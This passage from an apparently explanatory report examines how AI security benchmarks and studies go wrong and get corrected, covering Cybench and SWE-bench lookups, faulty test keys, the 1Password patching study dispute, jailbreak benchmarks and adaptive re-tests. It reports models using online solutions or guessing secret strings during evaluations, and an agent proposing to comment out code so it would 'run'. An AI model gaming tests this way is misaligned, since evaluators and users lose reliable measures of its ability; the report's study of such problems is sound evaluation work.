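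Cybench consists of hacking puzzles from past competitions, in which a solver has to find a secret string. Many contestants have posted solutions online. CAISI found that, across 40 puzzles, GPT-5 succeeded three times by using a solution or secret string it had found online, and o3 did so once. CAISI found no such successes among the other models it checked, including Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

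On SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix past bugs in open-source software. CAISI left internet access on so that agents could install the programs they needed. In two of 498 tasks, o3 used the connection to read a newer version of the software that contained the fix.

The effect on SWE-bench was tiny, at most 0.4 percentage points for o3, but it could have been larger on Cybench. If GPT-5 had only one attempt per puzzle, three lookups could have raised its score by as much as 7.5 points. The effect would be smaller if GPT-5 was among the models that CAISI ran several times per puzzle. The two models that succeeded were among the more capable ones tested, so lookup may exaggerate the lead of stronger models over weaker ones.

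CAISI warns that its software may have missed cases, so these counts are minimums. Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, but none guessed correctly.

Transcript review can't detect contamination, because a model that has memorized an answer can give it without looking it up. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of this problem. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it the models had seen in training.

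### Tests that accept the wrong thing or reject the right one

Benchmarks for exploiting and fixing vulnerabilities usually have a test program as their answer key, and such programs make mistakes in both directions. Two separate benchmarks called CVE-Bench provide examples. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities.)

*CVE-Bench* (2025), the web application test by Daniel Kang's group described in the previous section, checks whether the agent has caused a certain effect, such as making a server unresponsive. CAISI found that several models caused the effect without using the intended vulnerability. GPT-4o, for instance, flooded a server with random data until it stopped responding. The developers have since closed several such loopholes.

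Whether it is an error to count break-ins that used an unintended vulnerability depends on the claim. In Cheng and colleagues' results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 vulnerabilities in widely used software, Claude Mythos Preview broke into 226 targets but used the intended vulnerability in only 157 cases. For Claude Opus 4.6, the numbers were 36 and 15. The higher number measures how often a model can break in, while the lower one measures how often it can exploit a particular flaw.

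The other CVE-Bench tests whether models can *fix* vulnerabilities. Gatti Pinheiro (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, gave five models 20 real vulnerabilities in Python software, each described in three ways. The software's developers had often written no tests for their fixes, so Gatti Pinheiro had Claude Sonnet write them. Each test had to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the developers' fix.

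This check can't detect a test that accepts only the developers' own fix. On 28 May 2026, Gatti Pinheiro announced that five of the tests had rejected other valid fixes. Correcting the tests raised each model's score by three to seven points, or two to four of its 60 runs. The ranking stayed the same, with GPT-5.5 first at 50%. Unlike contamination and lookup, which inflate scores, these errors had made the models look worse than they were.

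According to Gatti Pinheiro, the correction also made four differences between OpenAI's models and the Laguna models statistically significant. But the published p-values match a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.03, 0.03, 0.055 and 0.08, so two of the four differences are not significant at the standard 0.05 level. The 60 runs also cover only 20 vulnerabilities, so they provide weaker evidence than 60 runs on separate vulnerabilities would.

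### What the remedies cost

Fresh incidents are the best protection against contamination, but they take a lot of work to turn into tests. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* estimates that turning one known vulnerability into a test takes 5 to 24 hours. Gatti Pinheiro estimates that detecting a meaningful difference between similar models would take about 700 tasks. Building that many would take 3,500 to 16,800 hours, or roughly two to eight years of full-time work for one person. Much of the set would lose its value once new models had trained on it.

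A model's training data may include the fix for a vulnerability that was announced after training, because developers often publish fixes months before anyone announces the vulnerability. Agents with internet access can also look up a recent incident as easily as an old one.

*Private test sets* stay useful longer than public ones, and CAISI keeps some tasks private for this reason. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the answer key. OpenZeppelin could dispute the Tempo items only because EVMbench had published them. A test set is also hard to keep private when the model is hosted, because every test sends the questions to the company that runs the model. The test set's owner could let a few independent experts inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and publish old tasks when new ones replace them.

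Transcript review is probably the least expensive remedy for anyone who already has the logs, because software does most of the reading. Blocking the internet is simpler, but restrictions can affect some models more than others. To prevent cheating, Gatti Pinheiro gave the agents no general command line. The two Laguna models tried to use one anyway in 22 of their 120 runs, wasting some of their limited turns. OpenAI's models never tried. Part of the gap between the two families may therefore come from the restriction.

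Checking the labels takes experts, but it can uncover many errors. For CyberChainBench, Huang and colleagues had an AI agent label 541 attacks and then reviewed every label by hand. They corrected 141 inconsistencies, so as many as 26% of the cases may have had an error. For tests of patches, a useful check is to write several different correct fixes and confirm that the test accepts all of them.

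A benchmark can also avoid an answer key by using tasks whose results can be checked directly. In the search through 2,849 live contracts, which cost $3,476 to run with GPT-5, an agent that ends up with more money on the simulated blockchain has found a real vulnerability. But nobody knows how many vulnerabilities those contracts contain, so the percentage found can't be calculated.

Checking the labels is probably the best place to start with an existing benchmark, because it can be quick and the corrections remain valid for later models. OpenZeppelin published its four objections 12 days after EVMbench came out. EVMbench's makers could have paid for the same review before release.

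## What happens to the record once a claim is shown to be wrong?

Usually very little happens. The paper stays up, the criticism appears somewhere else, and many people who saw the original figure never see the objection. arXiv does keep a public history of changes. Conferences rarely act on a wrong result, and companies decide for themselves whether to tell readers that they have edited a report. The password manager company 1Password published a study of AI-written security patches in August 2026 and revised it that October. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether the revision corrected anything.

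### arXiv and the conferences

An author who finds a mistake in an arXiv preprint can replace the file and describe the change in a comments field. arXiv gives the replacement a new version number and keeps the old versions with their dates, so anyone can compare the texts. The ordinary link opens the newest version, and a link with a version number always opens that version. If a paper is withdrawn, its earlier versions stay readable.

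arXiv's system for corrections works well for anyone who looks at the paper's arXiv page, but it doesn't reach someone who downloaded the PDF last year or read the figure in a newspaper. arXiv doesn't rule on whether a result is right, so a preprint about a broken defense can stay up unchanged for as long as its authors disagree with their critics.

Conference papers are harder to correct. Two of the four leading security conferences, IEEE S&P and ACM CCS, belong to publishers with formal retraction policies. The other two, USENIX Security and NDSS, publish their own proceedings, and it is unclear whether they have a comparable procedure. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the largest machine learning conferences mostly lack such a procedure.

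Even where a procedure exists, publishers seldom use it for wrong results. Nearly all the ACM retractions that Oppenlaender counted came from one incident. In 2021, University of Minnesota researchers withdrew a paper that IEEE S&P had accepted, but they did so because of an outcry over their methods, which included sending deliberately flawed patches to Linux developers. Sabre stayed on the same conference's program in 2024 after Carlini had publicly broken it. None of these conferences seems to have retracted a paper because someone broke the defense it proposed.

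Company reports have no common rule for corrections. MIT Sloan took down its ransomware paper without explaining what was wrong with it, and OpenAI changed EVMbench's totals without a note. 1Password did more than either to correct the record.

### What 1Password measured

1Password launched a research unit, Off-by-1 Labs, with a study of how well AI models repair security flaws. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, gave ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software. One was Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that can give an attacker full control of a machine. The team started on 20 May 2026 and published on 6 August. For each vulnerability and model, it used three working modes and nine prompts, with 20 attempts at every combination:

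6 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 20 = 6,480 patches

The team excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix, and had both models grade the remaining 6,080. By those grades, 26.0% of the patches closed the vulnerability and did no other damage. Another 20.1% closed it but wrongly changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

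The trade press covered this the same day, in Underhill's (2026) *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. TechRadar's *Shock horror* and Tarre's (2026) *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* followed on 7 August.

Some of the figures were misreported. An early version of CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* put the rate of complete, trouble-free fixes at 47%, which is close to 46.1%, the combined share of clean fixes and fixes that changed something else. 1Password's web page *Off-by-1 Labs* said that 20% of patches change the application's logic "when they successfully fix a vulnerability", but the 20% is a share of all patches. Among patches that closed the vulnerability without adding a new one, the share is 20.1 / 46.1, or 44%.

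Three critics published detailed objections in September. Davi Ottenheimer wrote on the blog flyingpenguin in the first half of the month, the security consultancy Trail of Bits posted a reanalysis on the 15th, and the researcher Suha Sabi Hussain followed on the 22nd.

### Wrong advice and missing tools

Trail of Bits (2026) examined the published code and data and found that two of the nine prompts, which account for 22% of the patches, told the model to make the wrong repair. The team discloses in the paper's abstract that it varied how correct the information was, but a reader who sees only the 26% figure would not guess this.

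The wrong advice turns out to explain little of the low result. The revised blog post, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), gives a clean-fix rate of 15% with incorrect guidance. If the two bad prompts averaged 15%, the rate for the other seven was

(0.26 − 0.22 × 0.15) / 0.78 ≈ 0.29

Leaving out the bad prompts would raise the headline figure by about three points. The rate was 31% with only carefully checked, correct guidance.

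flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) cites a much larger effect from the original paper, a drop in the fix rate from 65.0% with correct guidance to 15.2% with wrong guidance. That is hard to square with 31%. Perhaps the 65.0% covers fewer prompts, or also counts patches that closed the vulnerability but changed something else.

The limits on tools are a more serious problem. In one of the three modes, which produced 36% of the patches, the models couldn't compile or run any code. Few programmers would submit a Linux kernel patch they had never compiled. The team says it wanted to reproduce constraints that developers plausibly face, such as cost limits and default settings. Some cheap automated pipelines may well work like this, but an average over all three modes doesn't describe any of them.

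Trail of Bits also objects that ChatGPT ran at medium effort and Claude at high effort, neither at its maximum. Those were the default settings, so they seem fair for testing ordinary use, but not for supporting claims about the models' best performance.

The instructions also conflicted with the grading. When the team supplied a working exploit, it told the model to stop once the patch blocked that exploit. The graders then looked for other ways to exploit the same flaw, so a model could follow its instructions and still fail. The grade is a reasonable judgment of the patch, since anyone who runs the software needs every such exploit blocked, but it is a less fair measure of what the model could have done.

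Trail of Bits recalculated the results using only the trials in which models could run code and weren't told to apply the wrong fix, and found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit. The company acknowledges that blocking the exploit doesn't prove the repair is complete. The figure is generous because models were allowed to stop once they had blocked the exploit, and 1Password's is about equally harsh. The clean-fix rate for the same patches would have answered the objection better, but Trail of Bits didn't report it.

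### Six difficult bugs

The choice of vulnerabilities probably matters more than the prompts. Mierczuk and colleagues state in the paper that they required the real fix to touch several files, functions or code paths. The clean-fix rate ranged from 3% to 60% across the six vulnerabilities, and Trail of Bits puts the standard error of their average at about nine percentage points. Even if the six were a random sample of all complex vulnerabilities, the true average could lie anywhere between about 3% and 49%. The 1,080 attempts at each vulnerability don't narrow this range, because there are still only six vulnerabilities.

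*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, reports a higher figure from PatchBench, a broader test with 213 repair tasks in C and C++. Its makers countered memorized fixes and checked repairs against more than the supplied exploit. Under those conditions, AI systems repaired roughly half of the vulnerabilities. The best agent repaired 59%, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. The 26% repair rate is therefore probably too low for typical vulnerabilities, but the models were still far from reliable.

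### Models that graded their own patches

Each patch was graded by the model that wrote it and by the other model, and the published figures are averages of the two grades. For the patches that people also reviewed, the automated grade matched the human reviewers' in 65.9% of cases across the five possible outcomes, and in 87.7% on the simpler question of whether the original bug was gone.

flyingpenguin concludes that the graders were wrong one time in three. That may be too harsh. The study's design sent patches to human reviewers when the two models disagreed, so the reviewed cases were probably harder than average. Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel in an average.

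For two of the six bugs, however, the graders are known to have passed flawed patches. They treated the official Linux fix as correct, but it contained an off-by-one error, a miscount that the kernel's maintainers repaired in their next change. The same error appeared in 248 AI patches, and the graders caught it in only 24. The 224 misses are 3.7% of all patches. Counting them would raise the reported rate of new vulnerabilities from 4.5% to about 8%. If the graders marked all 224 as clean, correcting those grades would lower the headline rate from 26% to about 22%. For the Chrome vulnerability, the graders also passed many patches that had only moved the flaw to another part of the code.

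At least one grading error counted against the models. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the verdicts on ActiveMQ, a messaging program, penalized a change that a correct fix should make. Since ActiveMQ accounts for about a sixth of the patches, correcting this error would add little more than one percentage point to the overall rate.

On these six bugs, the true clean-fix rate was therefore more likely below 26% than above it, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that the company exaggerated how badly AI performs. The paper describes both grading failures around page 20, but the company's blog post still featured the uncorrected number and mentioned neither failure. Ottenheimer calls this disinformation for profit and has announced a complaint to regulators. The evidence shows poor judgment about what to emphasize, but people trying to deceive would probably not have documented the errors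 and released all 6,480 patches.

### Compared with what?

The study has no human baseline, so a reader can't tell whether 26% reflects weak models or difficult bugs. The first official fix for Copy Fail was faulty, and an expert who copied it exactly would not have produced a clean patch either.

Trail of Bits offered a comparison from its consulting work, where its engineers check the fixes that clients' developers write for the vulnerabilities they find. Of 2,265 first fixes from 2024 to 2026, 283 (12.5%) did not fully resolve the problem. This looks far better than the models' record, but the comparison is loose because the developers were working on their own software with a detailed report, and nobody had selected the bugs for difficulty. Trail of Bits says a direct comparison would need the same tasks and conditions. Its data suggests that human fixes also need checking, but doesn't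 show how people would have done on these six bugs.

### "Peer review" and thin references

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, was less concerned with the 26% than with the paper's use of "peer review" to describe comments from three industry colleagues. In academic publishing, the term means that an editor picks the reviewers and can reject the paper. noze's *Model-generated patches*, an August summary, repeated the company's wording and named the three as Casey Ellis, Jason Haddix and Mike Shema. A reader would have assumed a kind of independence that the arrangement didn't provide, even if the three reviewed the work carefully.

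Hussain also noted that the paper cites only 19 sources, most of them corporate blog posts, while claiming that very little prior work exists. It omits AutoPatchBench, a Meta benchmark on the same subject, and *Chasing Shadows*, the study of pitfalls described earlier. Hussain found small errors too, such as a figure of 2.8 that the text rounds to "roughly 4".

These problems don't change the 26%, but they do suggest that nobody checked the paper closely before release. An academic reviewer would probably have asked for the missing references. Hussain called for a correction or a retraction, and later reported hearing from security chiefs and academics who had noticed the same problems. Many had kept quiet because they feared a backlash or had nowhere to publish a criticism.

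### The critics' own ties

Trail of Bits had reason to dislike the study, because Mierczuk and colleagues devoted a case study to its project Patch the Planet and found fault with a patch for freenginx, a web server. Trail of Bits runs the project with OpenAI, and its engineers direct AI agents that write security patches for open-source software. The project produced 64 proposed code changes in its first week, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

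Trail of Bits disclosed the partnership in its reply and conceded that its freenginx patch had left one vulnerable path open and could crash the server. The maintainer's own replacement closed every path but caused the same crash. The company also reported that maintainers had merged 126 of the project's 186 submissions they had decided on by 14 September. In 91 of those 126, or 49% of the 186, they accepted the original security fix, though only four of the rejections were explicitly on technical grounds. Engineers had checked the patches before sending them, so these figures are little evidence of what the models do alone.

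The two sides of the dispute have professional ties. According to Hussain, the 1Password study's three authors had all come from Trail of Bits, as had Hussain. 1Password was using the study to introduce a new research unit, whose page promised "scientific rigor".

The conflict of interest matters less here than in many disputes, because 1Password had released its data and Trail of Bits linked to the exact version it analyzed, so anyone can count the prompts that gave wrong advice. The two companies also agree more than their headlines suggest. In June, Trail of Bits had written that AI had made finding bugs the easy part, and listed "writing a patch a maintainer will accept" among the hard parts that remained.

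### The revision of 26 October

1Password published a new edition of the paper on 26 October, 81 days after the first, and rewrote the blog post. The table compares the two versions.

| | August 2026 | After 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening of the paper's title | *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches* | *LLM-Generated Patches for Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities* |
| Clean-fix rate | 26.0% | 26.0%, with 31% for correct and 15% for incorrect guidance set beside it |
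| Failed or added a vulnerability | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| What the team had expected | Failures above 30% | Successes above 67% |
| The three outside readers | "Peer reviewed" the work | "Reviewed" the work |

The revised post also changes what the team says it expected, which is easy to miss. In the original paper, the team predicted that AI would fail or add new vulnerabilities more than 30% of the time, and the result confirmed this. According to the revised post, the team had predicted a success rate above 67%, and the result refuted it. The post doesn't explain why the two predictions point in opposite directions, and it is unclear when the second wording appeared.

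The post now acknowledges feedback that the team's constraints "may have limited what agentic patching tools could produce". It ends with a note that Keith Hoodlet is an author of the August paper but not of the October updates. Two weeks earlier, a podcast had introduced Hoodlet as head of the lab. The note doesn't explain the change, which could reflect a disagreement, a new job or simply who did the work.

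On a favorable reading, this was a fairly good clarification. The 26% was an accurate average of the grades the team had collected, so there was no arithmetic to correct. The scope of the claim misled people, and the new title limits it to complex, novel vulnerabilities. The opening paragraphs now show how much the guidance mattered. The company also kept its data public and asked for more criticism.

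On a less favorable reading, it was neither a correction nor a proper clarification. The post is still dated 6 August and has no notice at the top that it has changed. Only the note about Hoodlet mentions updates, and it doesn't list them. The post doesn't mention the 65.9% agreement with human reviewers or the 248 patches with the kernel error. The new PDF also appears to have replaced the old one at the same address. Trail of Bits' links to particular pages of the August paper would then open a different edition. On arXiv, both editions would have stayed available.

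"Clarification" fits the changes to the title and the guidance figures. But 1Password's post contains no correction of the grading errors, which are the most clearly wrong part of the study. *CVE-Bench*, the patching benchmark with five faulty tests, has a better notice. It is short and dated, appears at the top of the page, and covers what was wrong, how far the scores moved and whether the ranking changed.

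### Who heard about the revision?

The original figure was in use well before it was challenged. Ottenheimer reports that within five days, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria was advising against AI patching based on the figure. Hussain found that security teams had used it in their plans. Trail of Bits objected 40 days after publication, and the revision took twice as long.

The news outlets do not appear to have amended any of their August reports. According to its page data, Underhill's article was last changed two seconds after publication. It is unclear whether CyberScoop ever corrected its 47% figure.

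Later coverage didn't always reflect the criticism either. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, a podcast episode of 12 October, Bressers (2026) introduced the paper as "a breath of fresh air" for its scientific approach. The introduction doesn't mention the criticism, which was nearly a month old by then.

A reporter who reads the revised edition can still repeat the old message. The Japanese news site ITmedia covered the study under its new title on 2 December, but 山下 (2026) still wrote in the headline, *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証*, that three out of four AI patches are flawed. 山下 does explain in the article that the six vulnerabilities were complex, and that a plausible but wrong suggestion cut the clean-fix rate from 24.7% to 7.4%. But the headline is a fair summary of what 1Password still says, because the company kept the 26% figure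 near the top of its post.

Formal retraction might not have helped much more. *Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction. Some of the other passages were probably written before the notice appeared, and a paper can cite retracted work for harmless background. But a company's PDF lacks the official notices and databases that flag retracted journal articles, so its readers are even less likely to learn of a change.

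Wheeler's guide for open-source developers has the most careful account of the 1Password study. It gives the 26.0% and adds that news summaries often left out the restriction to complex vulnerabilities. On the same page, Wheeler describes Trail of Bits' objections, warns that the 86% is far too generous, and uses PatchBench for a better estimate. But even this guide lacks the 31% and 15% from the October revision, and it still links to the study under its August title.

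## Which checks catch errors before a deployment decision?

Few checks finish before a company has to decide whether to install a defense. Peer review takes months and rarely includes an attempt to break the defense, and public criticism may come late or never. The most useful check is usually an adaptive test, which the company can run on its own system. The table compares seven kinds of check, with rough times, for a claim like the one that the invented filter cut attack success from 60% to 1%.

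| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Time | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Missing tests, vague threat models | Bugs in the code, attacks nobody tried | Months | Mostly unpaid reviewers |
| Artifact evaluation | Missing or broken code, wrong numbers | Tests that were too easy | Often after acceptance | Volunteers |
| Adaptive re-test | Defenses that stop only known attacks | Attacks the testers don't think of | Days to weeks | The testers or the buyer |
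| Shared benchmark | Scores inflated by a lenient judge | Attacks outside the fixed set | Months to build | A consortium |
| Prize or bug bounty | Attacks the developers didn't expect | Flaws nobody bothers to look for | Weeks | The developer |
| Criticism by practitioners | Claims that contradict experience, bad labels | Claims that attract no attention | Days to months | The critics |
| Replication by AI agents | Broken code, rates that don't recur | Mistakes copied from the original test | Minutes to hours per paper | Whoever runs the agents |

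### Peer review and artifact evaluation

Peer reviewers mostly work from the text of a paper, which limits what they can find out. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) sorted ten common review criteria by how well a reviewer can verify them before the decision. They rated only one criterion, whether the paper reports everything it should, as fairly reliable. They rated technical correctness and reproducibility as "limited", because deep errors may surface only later and authors may never deliver the code they promised. These ratings are judgments, not measurements, but they fit the case of Sabre, which passed review at a leading conference despite reporting impossible results.

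A reviewer could still help with the hypothetical filter by noticing that the preprint contains no adaptive attack. Reviewers are better at noticing that a test is missing than at predicting its result. A buyer who knows what to look for can spot the same gap in a few minutes, without waiting for conference review.

Artifact evaluation is a conference's check that a paper's code and data exist, run and support its results. Papers that pass can earn badges. The check is usually optional, and Heye and colleagues note that conferences often perform it only after accepting a paper. Even the highest badge wouldn't show that the invented filter stops adaptive attacks.

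In March 2026, Heye and colleagues tested whether language models could take over some of this work. Their tool reads a paper, downloads its code and tries to run it. They compared its verdicts on 126 security papers with those of Olszewski's team, which had tried the same code by hand. The tool's accuracy was 72.22%. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

| | Code ran for Olszewski's team | Code didn't run for them |
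|---|---|---|
| Tool's verdict: runs | 9 | 11 |
| Tool's verdict: doesn't run | 24 | 82 |

Answering "doesn't run" every time would have been correct for 93 of the 126 papers (73.81%), so the tool's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The tool recognized only nine of the 33 sets of working code. Heye and colleagues write that it wrongly rejects about 7% of papers, but by these counts it rejected 24 papers with working code, or 19% of all the papers.

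A cheaper first stage used a small model to screen papers by their text alone and was meant to discard hopeless cases early. It discarded six of 130 papers, three of which had working code.

The models were weak by current standards. GPT-4o mini ran the code, and Llama 3.2 3B judged the text. In one trial run, the agent proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would "run" without errors. Newer agents are far more capable, as the 30 jailbreaks rebuilt for *Jailbreak Foundry* show, so 72% is a poor guide to what automated evaluation could achieve now. However, a better agent would still check only whether the code works.

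Published defenses often have no public code to test. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) collected 35 published defenses for machine learning systems, counting watermarks and fairness methods as defenses. Eleven had no public code, so a buyer who wanted to test one of them before deploying it would have had to rebuild it or ask its authors for a copy. Of 20 official releases for image data, 14 gave results close to the published ones, some after small repairs, and six would not run.

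Defenses can also interfere with one another. Sharma and colleagues combined them in pairs on a small image classifier, and in eight of 15 pairs at least one measured property got noticeably worse. For instance, adversarial training weakened the watermarks that developers use to prove a model is theirs. In some pairs, the order in which the team applied the defenses also changed the result. Filters for language models may behave differently, but a company that already runs two protections and adds a third should test all three together.

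### What a shared benchmark can tell a buyer

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs shared tests so that developers don't each have to invent their own. In October 2026 it published a test of eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. The team sent each model 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then reworded using known jailbreaks (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% across the eleven attacks counted. Maple, Yucel and colleagues call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

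Every model got the same requests and the same judge, so readers can compare the models more fairly than they could using success rates from separate papers. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some success rates from the papers that introduced the attacks. They blame this partly on differing definitions of success and partly on newer models that resist older attacks.

The test is static, though, because each attack is a single message that nobody revises after a refusal. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must average close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. They may have learned to recognize familiar jailbreaks or failed to understand the reworded requests. The judge may also have failed to decode some harmful replies. Maple and colleagues mention all these possibilities and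 can't yet tell which is right. In any case, a gap near zero for old attacks is weak evidence about how a model would respond to a new one.

The judge's error rates are puzzling. Compared with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. By the formula in the first section, such a judge would give a measured rate of

0.836 × α + 0.379 × (1 − α)

where α is the true share of unsafe replies. This can never fall below 37.9%, even for a model that always refuses, but the published rates are 11% and 19%. The error rates therefore can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. Perhaps the human-labeled sample contained more borderline replies and fewer plain refusals. If so, the judge did better on the full benchmark than on the sample, but nobody knows by how much, and a reader can't use these error rates to correct the results.

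Maple and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as precise, and they grade each model relative to a reference model. The comparison cancels errors that affect all models equally, but it doesn't help if the judge makes more mistakes with one model's style of answer than with another's.

MLCommons keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train against them, but lets approved auditors see the details. Outsiders have to rely on the team to report its own mistakes, and it did report one. It had used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the models under test, to help generate one of the attacks and choose settings for the others, which may have made the model look weaker than it is. The team calculated that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade.

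A buyer could reasonably use these results to avoid the weakest models, but not to predict whether a particular filter will withstand attacks, because the team didn't test any filters.

### Paying people to break a defense

Adaptive re-tests have the best record of exposing weak defenses, including all twelve in the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues. But outside researchers choose their own targets and may never test the product a company is about to buy. The company can run a smaller re-test itself. Many companies that can afford to install a filter could also afford several hundred queries on each of a few dozen scenarios.

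A successful attack in such a test proves that the tested version of the defense is vulnerable. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the defense is secure, since a defense can withstand hundreds of attacks and still be broken later.

Prizes and bug bounties, in which a developer pays outsiders for the flaws they report, bring in people with ideas the developer didn't have. They can also be cheap. The prizes in the contest Nasr and colleagues ran came to less than $40 per participant.

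How much an *unclaimed* prize shows depends on how many skilled people tried to win it. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of breaking the defense. With five people, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

With 60 people it is about 0.95. A developer who points to an unclaimed prize should therefore report how many people took part and for how long. The rules also have to define success, as the InstaHide challenge's rules did. If a bounty program forbids participants from publishing their findings, the developer may learn of a flaw that buyers never hear about.

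### Practitioners and AI agents

Practitioners can often spot a wrong claim because it contradicts what they see at work, as several did with the MIT Sloan ransomware figure. Their criticism is free to the buyer, but nobody assigns them to read a given paper, and their objections are taken less seriously than a reviewed publication. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that debates on social media can be decided by who has the larger following, and that authors can simply deny a valid criticism until people lose interest. They describe a paper submitted to ICLR 2025, whose authors Schaeffer publicly accused of suppressing contrary evidence. The senior reviewer in charge rejected the paper, but the conference overruled that reviewer and gave it a special distinction. This account comes from the critic's side, and Schaeffer and colleagues concede that such anecdotes probably have another.

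A buyer doesn't have to decide which side is more trustworthy if the criticism includes something to check, as OpenZeppelin's objections to EVMbench did.

AI agents make replication much cheaper, but so far they have mostly shown that a published attack or result can be reproduced under its original rules. Having agents attack a defense, as Google DeepMind did in November 2026, is a more informative test of it. As agents get better at this, buyers' tests will cost less and find more weaknesses. Criminals can use the same agents, so last year's test may be a poor guide to this year's attackers. Someone still has to read a sample of the transcripts, since an agent that would disable a program to make it "run" might also report an attack that never worked.

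### Why arXiv's new rules stop careless papers more than wrong results

arXiv has tightened its rules four times since October 2025, and none of the changes involves testing whether a result is right.

*Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv would accept computer science surveys and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder reported that AI tools had made surveys easy to mass-produce and that many were little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule doesn't apply to papers that report experiments, such as a preprint about a new filter.

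In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. An academic email address had been enough before.

The third change, in May 2026, was a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced it on X. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation," as quoted by 404 Media. Invented references are the typical example. After the ban, authors must get their papers through peer review before arXiv will accept them. Ars Technica (2026) called this requirement permanent, but CERN Courier suggests that arXiv normally lifts it after three such papers. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting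 AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

arXiv's newest rule, in effect since 1 October 2026, limits each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. This adds to a 2024 limit of three active submissions at any time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) presents the new limit as a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. According to the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the new limit applies across all subjects and includes rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits.

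telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, expects large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns as submitter. telescoper also wondered whether it covers replacements of existing papers. The rule refers to *new* submissions, so authors can presumably still post a corrected version without using up their allowance.

Submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they produced almost 9,000 support requests. Gault (2026) quotes Dietterich's complaint that a fairly small group of authors takes up so much of the volunteer moderators' time that other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that October, the first month of the cap, set another record with 42,152 submissions. This doesn't prove that the cap failed, since the total might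 have been higher without it.

These rules work best against carelessness that leaves evidence in the paper. A moderator can look up a suspicious reference and confirm within a minute that it doesn't exist. Testing a defense only with weak attacks leaves no such evidence, so the invented filter would pass all four rules if its authors had an endorsement, had checked their text and hadn't submitted much else that month. A moderator would have to attack the filter to find the flaw. In September, even one hour of testing per paper would have taken about 250 people working full time.

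arXiv has never promised this kind of check. Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes its mission as sharing papers "quickly and freely", which is different from judging their quality. The rules may still remove some wrong results indirectly, because authors who don't check their references probably don't check their experiments either.

Checks can also slow down criticism. The paper by Schaeffer and colleagues is a position paper from June 2025. Four months later, arXiv would have required a journal or conference to accept it before they could post it.

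### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, each set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track for papers that dispute earlier ones. Researchers could also use the track to criticize their own past work. Researchers whose paper is disputed would take part in the review, and the conference would link the published critique to the original. Reviewers would look for rigorous criticism of a central claim in an influential paper and reject complaints about small details.

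The proposal has a precedent. NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks because its ordinary process gave people too little reason to work on them. Schaeffer and colleagues think refutations have the same problem, and suggest starting with a pilot.

One objection to a conference track for critiques is that conferences already publish good ones, such as Athalye and colleagues' 2018 re-test of nine image defenses at ICML. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that critics have a harder time in review than other authors, because many reviewers don't care about the disputed paper and a few have ties to it. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, which Schaeffer and colleagues hope to prevent with strict criteria and a right of reply.

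Critiques can also be wrong. In 2025, a team reported that an image defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, but later found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. In the DEEPSEC case, the mistakes were also in the re-test. These cases seem to support the track, since critics already publish such errors without any review.

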